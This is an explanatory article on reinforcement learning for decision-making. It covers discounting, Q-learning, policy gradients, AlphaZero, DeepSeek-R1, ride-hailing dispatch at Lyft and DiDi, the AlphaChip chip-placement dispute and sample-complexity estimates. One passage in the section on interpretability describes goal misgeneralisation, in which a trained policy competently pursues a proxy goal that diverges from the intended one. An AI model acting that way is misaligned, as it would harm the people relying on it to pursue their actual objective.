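# Reinforcement learning for decision-making: the limits of scaling it and of explaining it

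## What reinforcement learning is and why it suits sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get good scores more often. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1990s survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, lists three lasting difficulties among the field's central issues: choosing between trying new actions and repeating those that have worked, learning from feedback that arrives late, and coping with situations the program can only partly observe.

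Reinforcement learning suits sequential decisions, in which each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists applications including board games, climate control, driving and the navigation of stratospheric balloons, and AI companies now use the method to train language models to reason. Some of the resulting systems follow strategies that nobody showed them. The systems also tend to need enormous amounts of experience, and the reasons for their decisions are hard to recover, which are both problems for anyone who has to choose such a system or judge one already in use.

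### The parts of a decision problem

An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. Its environment is everything it acts on. A state s describes the situation at one moment, an action a is one of the choices available to the agent, and the reward r is a single number the agent receives after acting. The agent's policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

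Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the total reward from a point onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours quick success. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, while all rewards count equally at γ = 1, which is safe when the task has a fixed and known length. As a rough guide, an agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or about 20 steps at γ = 0.95.

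A Markov decision process combines these parts into a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), the discount factor, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Real problems often break this assumption. For example, a thermometer measures the temperature of the air in a room but not the heat stored in its walls. Computing the best policy exactly under such partial observation is, in general, intractable. Engineers therefore give the policy its last few observations, or add memory to the network, and treat the result as the complete state.

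A value function estimates the return that an agent can expect. V(s) is the value of a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. For the best possible policy, the values obey the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In this equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the action that makes this total largest. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability. The equation reduces a problem about the whole future to a set of one-step problems whose solutions must be consistent with each other.

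If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can estimate V without trial and error. It starts from any guess at V, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats. Murphy shows that each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting the error to a hundredth therefore takes up to 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99, so looking further ahead takes more computation even with a perfect model. Reinforcement learning is useful when the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to sweep.

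### A building that can buy its cooling early

Suppose a building needs 10 units of cooling in the afternoon and none in the morning. A unit costs 1 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. The building can store cooling bought in the morning, but 20% is lost before the afternoon. A controller that minimises only the present cost buys nothing in the morning and pays 30 in the afternoon. A controller that plans ahead buys 12.5 units in the morning for 12.5, and the 10 units that remain meet the afternoon's need.

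To write this as a Markov decision process, let the state be the time of day and the contents of the store, and let the reward be the bill with a minus sign. To keep the sums short, the morning offers only two actions: buy nothing or buy 12.5 units. The day always ends after two steps, so γ can be 1. The Bellman equation then gives:

Q(morning, buy nothing) = 0 + V(afternoon, store empty) = −30

Q(morning, buy 12.5) = −12.5 + V(afternoon, store full) = −12.5

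Buying nothing gives an immediate reward 12.5 higher than buying ahead, but its value is 17.5 lower. The short-sighted controller buys nothing because it compares only immediate rewards. Confusing reward with value is the first practical pitfall listed in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026).

The discount factor can change the agent's decision. With discounting, buying nothing is worth −30γ, so the agent buys ahead only if γ exceeds 12.5/30, or about 0.42. Almost any sensible setting meets that condition. But a real controller may act every five minutes, and if the purchase and the bill are six hours apart, 72 steps separate them. The condition then becomes γ⁷² > 0.42, which requires a γ of about 0.988 or more. At γ = 0.95, the afternoon bill of 30 is discounted to only 0.75 in the morning, so the controller buys nothing again, even though the building and the prices have not changed.

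### Learning from estimates of value

The calculation above used the prices and the storage loss. An agent that knows neither has to find the values by acting. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and after each step applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes one real reward. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that it updates an estimate toward a target that itself contains an estimate, as do all temporal-difference methods, the family it belongs to.

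The table follows the pre-cooling agent over four days. All estimates start at zero, η = 1, γ = 1, and the agent chooses "buy nothing" when estimates are tied.

| Day | Morning purchase | Total paid | Q(afternoon, store empty) | Q(morning, buy nothing) | Q(morning, buy 12.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −30 | −30 | −12.5 |
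| 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −30 | −30 | −12.5 |

On day 1 the bill of 30 changes only the afternoon estimate, because the morning update happened before the bill arrived. On day 2 the morning update copies the −30 from the afternoon estimate into the value of "buy nothing". That action now looks bad, so on day 3 the agent tries the other one, pays 12.5, and buys ahead from then on. Later costs and savings thus affect the values of earlier actions, moving back one step per day.

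Murphy works through a similar case, a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. The last square gets its value of 1 in the first run, the middle square 0.9 in the second, and the first square 0.81 in the third. With 72 steps between purchase and bill, the plain rule would need about 72 further days to carry the cost back to the morning. This illustrates how data needs grow with the horizon, the number of decisions over which consequences must be traced. Learning is faster when targets include several real rewards before relying on an estimate.

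The agent in the table was also lucky that its estimates started at zero. Zero is optimistic when every reward is a cost, so the untried action looked attractive. If the estimate for the morning purchase had started at −50, the agent would have kept paying 30 a day forever. This is the problem of exploration against exploitation. An agent has to try actions that look worse to learn whether they are, and each trial may cost something. A simple remedy is to pick an action at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent makes the untried purchase on 5% of mornings, so it waits 20 days on average for the first one. After it has learned to prefer the purchase, it still skips it at random on 5% of mornings, which costs 17.5 each time, or 0.875 a day on average. Lowering ε over time limits this cost.

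Weather can make the worse habit look better on a single day. If a mild afternoon needs only 4 units, an agent that bought nothing in the morning pays 12, slightly less than the 12.5 it would have paid by buying ahead as usual. Credit assignment is the general problem of working out which decisions deserve the credit or blame for an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to a paper Marvin Minsky published in 1961. They attribute the difficulty to the feedback in most decision problems, which is late, noisy and contains little information about causes. In one of their examples, the first action alone determines whether a reward arrives at the end, but an agent that sees only the final reward has no direct way of knowing that. They add that as tasks grow more complex, each action affects a smaller part of the outcome, so the agent has to detect smaller differences in value.

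### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, first records a rollout, one complete run of the policy from start to finish. It then applies

θ ← θ + η Σ γᵗ [ Gₜ − b(sₜ) ] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of the rollout. Moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the chosen action more probable. The bracketed term, the return that followed the action minus a baseline b, sets the sign and size of the move. The baseline is often an estimate of the state's value.

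A pre-cooling policy with one parameter starts by buying ahead on half of all mornings. Its average return is −21.25, which can serve as the baseline. After a morning purchase, the return is −12.5, which is 8.75 above the baseline, so the update makes buying ahead more probable. After a morning without a purchase, the return is 8.75 below the baseline, so the update makes not buying less probable, which also raises the probability of buying ahead. With a logistic policy and η = 0.1, either update raises that probability from 50% to about 61% in one day. Without the baseline, the average update would be the same, but every day with a morning purchase would make buying ahead less probable, because a negative return lowers the probability of the chosen action.

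The basic form of REINFORCE has no value function and no Bellman equation. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues from this that both are optional tools, and that the problem of learning through interaction to reach a goal defines the field. That seems right, and it means that a weakness of bootstrapping, which only some algorithms use, need not affect the others.

According to Murphy, Q-learning may diverge when a neural network replaces the table, because errors in the estimates feed into the targets for other estimates. Policy gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, but they can learn slowly because returns vary so much between whole rollouts. Many systems combine the two approaches in actor-critic methods, where a learned value function (the critic) supplies the baseline, and often part of the return, for training a policy (the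 actor).

The update rules also differ in the experience they can use. REINFORCE is on-policy, meaning it learns only from rollouts of the current policy, so each update makes earlier rollouts out of date. Q-learning is off-policy. Its target uses the value of the best next action under the current estimates, whatever the agent did next, so it can reuse old trials, human demonstrations or the logs of a controller built without machine learning. Bootstrapping methods can also be on-policy. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy because its target uses the value of the action the agent actually took next.

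Off-policy learning makes years of the building's existing records usable. Learning only from such a fixed record, with no new trials, is called offline reinforcement learning. But if the old controller never bought cooling in the morning, the records contain no morning purchases, and the estimated value of buying then is never updated. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds the optimal values assumes that the data cover every action in every state repeatedly.

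### Why trial and error can beat instruction

None of the updates above included a correct action. In supervised learning, a program learns to reproduce labelled examples, so an engineer would have to label every morning with the right purchase, which would require having already solved the problem. Reinforcement learning needs only the bill to score the agent's choices. The agent is also trained to minimise the whole day's cost, even though most of it comes after the decision. And because the agent is scored on results rather than similarity to an expert, the method doesn't limit it to an expert's level of performance.

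AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the standard demonstration. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess by playing against itself, starting from a neural network with random weights and using the rules but no human games. The network was trained to predict each game's result (−1, 0 or +1) from the positions in that game, and to match its move probabilities to the choices of a look-ahead search that the network itself guided. After four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program that evaluated positions using features people had designed and tuned. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70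 million.

During those four hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated games. The rules of chess also gave the program a perfect simulator that took little computation to run. Buildings have no such simulator. Silver and colleagues used the same learning procedure for every game but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

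Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide more recent evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company took a language model that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained it further on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without supplying human examples of reasoning. It rewarded correct final answers and a required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received a weight equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training made answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable. If 4 of the 16 are correct and format is ignored, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are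 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps. DeepSeek's explanation is that imitation limits a model to the quality of its human examples, while a reward for correct answers leaves it free to find better methods. The result fits that explanation, though the starting model had already absorbed much human reasoning from its training text. This freedom also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

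### What it means to scale, and what it means to interpret

People who say that reinforcement learning "does not scale" can mean three things. The first is that it struggles with longer and harder problems. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so more decisions separate a cause from its effect than in the two-step example. The second concerns whether more computing power, used for training or for looking ahead at the moment of decision, produces a better policy, and how predictably. Researchers try to answer that with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict performance from resources. The third concerns the number of agents or actions. If 20 rooms each have 5 cooling settings, the building has 5²⁰ joint actions, about 95 trillion, which is too many for a computer to find the maximum in the Q-learning update by trying them all.

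Progress on one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others. AlphaZero used more computing power very effectively to play better, but that is not evidence about how well reinforcement learning would work on a problem with 20 interacting controllers and no simulator.

"Interpretable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that someone can find out why the agent took a particular action, such as buying 12.5 units on Tuesday morning. In the worked example the answer is in the table, where −12.5 is higher than −30. But the −30 is only a total, with no record of the prices or needs that produced it, and a neural network replaces the table with weights that nobody can look up in the same way. "Interpretable" can also mean that an operator can tell how the policy behaves overall, across all prices and seasons. For the building, the policy can be stated as a single rule, which is to buy ahead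 whenever the morning price divided by 0.8 is below the afternoon price. A trained network may follow this rule everywhere, or only in the conditions it met in training.

The hardest question is what goal the policy pursues. Suppose electricity was always cheap in the morning during training. A policy that minimises the day's cost and a policy that fills the store every morning would then behave identically, so they would earn the same return and pass the same tests on past data. If the electricity company swaps the two prices, the cost-minimising policy waits and pays 10 in the afternoon, while the store-filling policy still buys in the morning and pays 37.5. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the policy competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but no longer does. Even an accurate explanation of Tuesday's purchase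 would not have distinguished the two policies unless it covered what they would do at other prices.

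## Deciding whether a problem needs reinforcement learning

Before choosing reinforcement learning, it makes sense to check whether a simpler method would do the job. In the pre-cooling example, one would.

### Simpler ways to make decisions

One option is to forecast whatever is uncertain with a prediction model and pass the forecast to an optimiser, a conventional program that computes the best decision. Suppose the building needs 10 units of cooling on hot afternoons and 4 on mild ones, and the forecast gives a 30% chance of heat. Buying 5 units in the morning covers a mild afternoon and costs 10.4 on average, including the extra cooling on hot days. Buying 12.5 units covers either kind of day and costs 12.5, while buying nothing costs 17.4 on average. The optimiser therefore chooses 5 units. It needs the probabilities to find this answer, because given only the average need of 5.8 units,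 it would choose 7.25, which costs about 11.0 on average.

A contextual bandit learns by trial and error which action earns the most immediate reward in each situation. It treats each decision as separate, like an agent with γ = 0, so it doesn't account for delayed consequences. A typical use is choosing which article to show a website visitor. If a bandit were scored only on the morning's bill, it would act like the short-sighted controller and never buy ahead. But an engineer could treat the whole day as one decision and score it by the day's total bill. The bandit would then need to try each of the two purchases only once. This works as long as the store is empty every night, so that no day affects the next.

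Model predictive control uses a known model to plan. At each step, the controller predicts the results of possible plans over a fixed window, such as the next 12 hours. It picks the best plan, carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and plans again. Frequent replanning limits the damage from errors in the model.

Search methods suit problems that someone needs to solve only once and for which a program can score any proposed solution. Simulated annealing is an old and widely used example, and its basic form carries nothing over from one problem to the next. It starts from a complete solution and makes small random changes, keeping every change that lowers the cost and keeping a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). At T = 0.005, a change that adds 0.005 to the cost has a 37% chance of being kept, and one that adds 0.02 has a 2% chance. The "temperature"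 T falls during the run, so the search can escape from mediocre solutions early on and later accepts almost nothing but improvements.

### Four questions, in order

If actions don't change later situations, a prediction model or a bandit is enough, and anything more adds cost and risk for no gain. Whether they do can depend on what the engineer counts as one decision, as in the whole-day bandit example.

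If actions do have later effects, the next question is whether a model already exists that is accurate enough to rank the options correctly and fast enough to plan with in the time available. If so, planning is usually better, because it needs no trial and error and an engineer can inspect the reasons for each action. Chess is an exception, because the rules gave AlphaZero a perfect model but the game has far too many positions to search exhaustively.

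The decision depends partly on whether success can be measured, because an agent optimises the number it receives. If that number leaves out something important, more training can make the result worse. Planners and search programs have the same weakness, but correcting a formula in a planner is easier than retraining a policy.

The last question is how much harm a bad trial can do. A poor recommendation on a website does almost none, while a poor drug dose can kill. When trials could do serious harm, the agent has to learn from past records or a simulator, and each has its own problems.

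For the building, the answer to the first question is yes, because the morning purchase changes the afternoon. If the engineers know the prices, the cooling need and the storage loss, they also have a model. Each unit bought in the morning costs 1 and saves 2.4 in the afternoon, so the planner buys the full 12.5 units. The bill measures success, and the consequences of a bad trial don't matter because no trials are needed. The planner still works if the day is divided into five-minute steps, because it adds up the costs over all the steps at once, without the day-by-day learning that slowed the Q-learning agent.

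The model doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose the planner's model has a 20% loss but the store really loses 30%. The planner buys 12.5 units, has only 8.75 left in the afternoon, and pays 16.25 in total. The lowest possible bill is about 14.3, and a controller that never buys ahead pays 30. Buying ahead saves money as long as the loss is below two thirds. Reinforcement learning becomes worth considering when nobody can write down or fit a model of this quality, perhaps because many rooms, occupants and machines interact.

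### Matching drivers to riders

All four answers favour reinforcement learning for matching ride-hailing drivers with passengers. Each trip moves a driver to a new place, which affects who can serve the next request. Nobody has an accurate model of where requests will appear. Fares and completed trips give a reasonable measure of success, and a bad match usually delays someone by a few minutes.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American company Lyft changed the way it matches drivers with riders. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting requests and free drivers into a batch. It gives each possible pair a weight, and a standard optimiser finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight. Favouring short pickup times is an obvious way to set the weights, but it can work badly when few drivers are free, because the nearest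 driver may be far away and a long pickup leaves that driver less time to serve other riders.

Lyft kept the optimiser and used reinforcement learning to set the weights. Its system estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours, and updates the estimate with a temporal-difference rule as trips happen. The weight of a match is then

r + (1 − p) [ γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

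where r is the expected fare, p the chance of cancellation, d the length of the trip, and s′ the driver's state at the destination. Suppose a driver's present location is worth $100. One request pays $30 and ends in a suburb worth $70, while another pays $20 and ends downtown, where the value is $105. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip has a weight of 0 and the downtown trip a weight of 25. A system that looked only at fares would choose the suburb.

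Treating each driver as a separate agent kept the problem manageable, since a city has an enormous number of possible joint assignments. Lyft also represented the values as a simple weighted sum of features such as location and time of day, rather than with a neural network, which Azagirre and colleagues considered too opaque for such a critical system.

The gain was hard to measure. In an ordinary A/B test, Lyft would have used the new method for half its riders and the old one for the rest. But both groups share the same drivers, so if the new method positioned drivers better, the comparison group would benefit too. Lyft instead ran a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the two methods. Lyft partly randomized the order, then reversed the first week's assignments in the second week so that it tested both methods in each hour of the week. Most measures took two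 to three hours to settle after a switch, because the new method could move drivers only by giving them trips. Lyft therefore needed periods longer than four hours, and it discarded the data around each switch.

The experiment ran for about a month in 2021 across Lyft's markets, with short-sighted matching as the control. The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, a figure that depends on its internal models as well as on the experiment.

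The Chinese company DiDi measured smaller gains. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week test in five cities that alternated every three hours between a learned method and the company's standard short-sighted one. Driver income rose by 1.34% on average when cities were weighted by number of requests, but by only about 0.58% unweighted. Results ranged from a gain of 1.98% to a loss of 0.74%, and the larger cities did best. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that short-sighted matching already works well in small cities, where drivers and requests are sparse. DiDi's simulator had predicted a gain of 4.28% in the city where the real gain was 1.98%.

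DiDi's three-hour test periods may have been too short to show the full benefit. If its markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, they were still adjusting to the switch for much of each period. After the full launch in another market, DiDi compared that market with others before and after the change and estimated a 5.35% improvement in a major performance measure. This is weaker evidence than the alternating test, because other events could have affected one market and not the rest.

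Besides using a learned value function, the DiDi system estimated the probability that each trip would be completed and used a bandit to choose the minimum probability required for a match. A bandit was enough for that choice because DiDi treated the threshold as a repeated choice whose results it could see within minutes. The test measured all these parts together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from looking further ahead.

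*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the useful lesson from the DiDi case that reinforcement learning can estimate the later consequences of each match while a conventional optimiser still makes the assignment. The same lesson fits Lyft's case. Both companies compared their systems with short-sighted matching, so the results are good evidence that looking ahead helps, but they don't show that reinforcement learning beats an optimiser supplied with good demand forecasts. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues cite earlier work in which an optimiser of that kind beat nearest-driver matching in simulation. They object that the method relies too heavily on its assumptions about supply and demand to be practical. That is plausible, but they did not include such a method in their live test.

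### The dispute over chip layouts

Computer chip designers have to decide where to put macros, which are large blocks such as memories. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an agent that produced layouts in under six hours. They said these layouts were as good as or better than human designs in power use, speed and area.

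The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then places the much smaller standard cells, and the agent receives a single reward, the negative of a proxy cost. The proxy combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion, because computing the finished chip's real properties takes much longer.

This problem looks less suited to reinforcement learning than dispatch does. Each placement restricts the next, but only because the method places macros in sequence. Nothing irreversible happens until the company manufactures the chip, and a search program can move any macro at any time. Software can also score any complete layout. The answers to the four questions therefore favour search. The best argument for reinforcement learning is that an agent can practise on earlier chips and then lay out a new one faster or better, which basic simulated annealing cannot do.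 Google calls this practice pre-training, and much of the dispute is about it.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested Google's method on other chip designs and found that simulated annealing and human designers did better. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with an unpublished study from inside Google and concluded that the method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. In a later version published in *Communications of the ACM*, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he wrote that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results.

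*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023, and in September 2024 it published an addendum to the paper and removed the editor's note about the concerns. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version. The criticism continued. DatacenterDynamics reported in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* that an expert who had reviewed the original paper retracted a commentary praising it, and that Markov said none of the major concerns had been addressed.

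In Google's fullest reply, *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected that the 2023 replication had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested older kinds of chip. They said that on one public processor design, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one produced in 6. They also reported that Markov had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote the internal Google study. Goldie and her co-authors had an interest too, since they were defending their own invention, as did Kahng, who had helped to develop RePlAce, one of the programs that Google said it had beaten.

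Goldie and colleagues also described a 2020 test on 20 blocks of Google's AI processors (TPUs). Engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than human designers did. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the full comparison, so outsiders can't check it. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, including 25 in the Trillium generation. This shows that its engineers find the method useful, but not that it beats the best alternatives given the same resources.

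Cheng's group answered the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which revises the 2023 work and was accepted by a peer-reviewed journal in December 2025. They tested Google's pre-trained model as well as agents trained from scratch, trained for twice the recommended amount and added more modern designs. They also strengthened simulated annealing by running 80 searches in parallel and periodically replacing the weaker ones with copies of the best.

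| Comparison | Pre-training | Computing power for the agent | Chips | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2021 | 20 chip blocks, 48 hours | 16 GPUs, 512 data collectors | Google's own, below 7 nm | Human designers, RePlAce, simulated annealing |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | None | 8 GPUs, 26 data collectors | Mainly 45 nm and 12 nm | Human designers, simulated annealing, commercial software |
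| Cheng and colleagues, updated | Google's released model, plus their own attempts | 8 GPUs, 256 data collectors | 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm | Human designers, stronger simulated annealing, commercial software |

In the table, a data collector is a program that generates practice layouts for the agent. A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer manufacturing technology.

The updated results favour the simpler method, though not on every measure. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of nine test cases. After the commercial software had finished each layout, the simulated annealing layouts had shorter wiring than those from Google's pre-trained model in seven of nine. The pre-trained model did better on total timing violations in about half the cases (six of nine according to the paper's text, but fewer in its table). Human designers generally beat the pre-trained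 model on the larger designs.

For one design, fine-tuning the pre-trained model cost roughly $2,100 (64 hours on equipment that rents for about $33 an hour), while simulated annealing cost $36 (11 hours at about $3.20 an hour). Training was also unstable, and of two runs with the same settings on the same machine, one could succeed and the other fail. Simulated annealing gave identical results when repeated with the same random seed.

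The evidence on pre-training is mixed. On a design with 133 macros, agents trained from scratch reached good layouts about as quickly as pre-trained ones, contrary to Google's result. On a version with 532 macros, training from scratch failed but Google's pre-trained model succeeded, which supports Google's claim that earlier experience helps. Simulated annealing still found a slightly better layout of the larger version, in 10 hours compared with 189.

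The two sides also disagree about computing power. Cheng and colleagues used half as many GPUs and collectors as the *Nature* paper but trained for longer. They cite a follow-up study by Google researchers to argue that extra collectors only save time. Goldie and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that more GPUs produce better layouts, but it tested at most 8 GPUs, the number Cheng's group used. The difference in computing power therefore seems unlikely to explain the results, although nobody has ruled it out.

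Both methods also optimise proxy cost, which is a questionable target. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good layouts of one chip and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by properties of the finished chip. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for total timing violations. Goldie and colleagues correctly reply that weak proxies are common in machine learning, but the weak agreement still makes a lower proxy cost poor evidence of a faster chip for either method.

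The largest open question is whether pre-training on a company's own chips would change the outcome. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip letting researchers train AI on custom chip* reports that Google's researchers recommend it, and Google has far more designs suitable for pre-training than any university. Cheng's group pre-trained its own models on variants of a few designs, but those models did worse than Google's released model, and some of the larger pre-training runs failed. AlphaChip may therefore work better inside Google than on public designs.

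Outsiders can't test that without Google's data. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmarks showing AlphaChip's performance and received none. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. On the public evidence, a company with a new chip to lay out should try simulated annealing and commercial software first. Reinforcement learning would be worth considering if the company had many similar chips to train on and could compare the finished designs at equal cost.

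## Estimating and finding the experience needed for training

Once a team has chosen reinforcement learning, it has to work out how much experience the agent will need and where to get it. A rough estimate takes a few minutes and can rule out a plan before anyone builds it.

### A first estimate

The simplest estimate applies to an agent that keeps a table of values, as in the pre-cooling example, and has a simulator that it can start from any state. For rewards between 0 and 1, Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that estimating the best possible values to within ε takes a number of simulated steps of the order of

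SA / [(1 − γ)³ ε²]

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also proved that no method can do much better on the hardest problems of this kind. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The product SA counts the entries in the table. The agent has to sample every entry because, with a table, it can't learn about one entry from another. The ε² comes from averaging random outcomes, where halving the error takes four times as many samples. The remaining term comes from looking ahead. A return can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so it can vary more as γ rises, and errors add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The power is 3 because the limit on how much the whole return can vary also limits the total noise across the steps. It would be 4 if the noise could be at its largest at every step.

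With 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formula gives 10⁷ samples at γ = 0.9 and 10¹⁰ at γ = 0.99. Part of that thousandfold increase comes from a stricter relative precision, because an error of 1 is 10% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.99. If an error of 10% is acceptable in both cases, the second figure falls to 10⁸.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year, so one building would need 95 years to supply 10⁷ samples and 95,000 years to supply 10¹⁰. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second would supply 10⁷ samples in 17 minutes and 10¹⁰ in 12 days. The pre-cooling agent needed a discount factor γ of about 0.988 to favor buying ahead at five-minute steps, which puts it close to the 10¹⁰-sample case.

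These figures describe the worst case. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it may need far less experience, but the guarantee no longer holds. The formula is most useful for comparing designs. For example, adding a sensor with ten possible readings multiplies the number of states by ten, and doubling how far the agent looks ahead multiplies the samples needed by eight at the same ε.

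The number of actions can grow even faster. If one controller sets the cooling in 20 rooms with 5 settings each, A is the 95 trillion joint actions counted earlier. Using 20 separate controllers reduces this to 100 entries for each state. Lyft made a similar reduction by treating each driver as an agent. However, each controller then learns in an environment that contains 19 others, and its experience goes out of date whenever they change their behaviour. Separate controllers may also fail to learn that two rooms shouldn't draw on the same chiller at once.

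### Rewards that arrive only at the end

A simulator that can start anywhere also removes the problem of finding the reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after one exact sequence of H choices, each with two options. Random attempts succeed with probability 1/2ᴴ, so the first success takes 2ᴴ attempts on average. That is about a million attempts for 20 choices and a billion for 30. At one attempt a day, even 10 choices would take nearly three years.

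The number of attempts an agent needs depends largely on whether it can see its progress. If every wrong choice visibly sends it back to the start, an agent that remembers what it has tried makes at most one mistake per choice and needs no more than 21 attempts for 20 choices. If right and wrong choices look the same until the end, memory helps only by preventing repeats, and the agent still needs about half a million attempts on average.

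Past records have a similar problem when they contain one score for a whole run, such as a daily bill in place of 288 five-minute costs. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data this requires. If the score is the sum of the hidden step rewards, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, where H is the number of steps in a run. With a visible reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². The single score therefore adds a factor of about H, or 288 for the building. They proved that this increase is unavoidable by analyzing a problem with two actions and no randomness in how states change, so the increase comes entirely from the missing step rewards.

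Their estimate also grows in proportion to a coverage ratio, which is how often the best policy makes a particular choice divided by how often that choice appears in the records. If the best policy buys cooling every morning and the old controller did so on 1% of mornings, the ratio is at least 100.

Learning can take far more runs when a run counts as a success only if every step is right. Ren and Xie show that any method learning from such records may need on the order of 2ᴴ runs, where H is the number of steps, even when the coverage ratio is no more than 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires about 260,000 runs before the expected shortfall can drop below one eighth. Almost every run in their example fails, and a failed run contains no information about which step was wrong.

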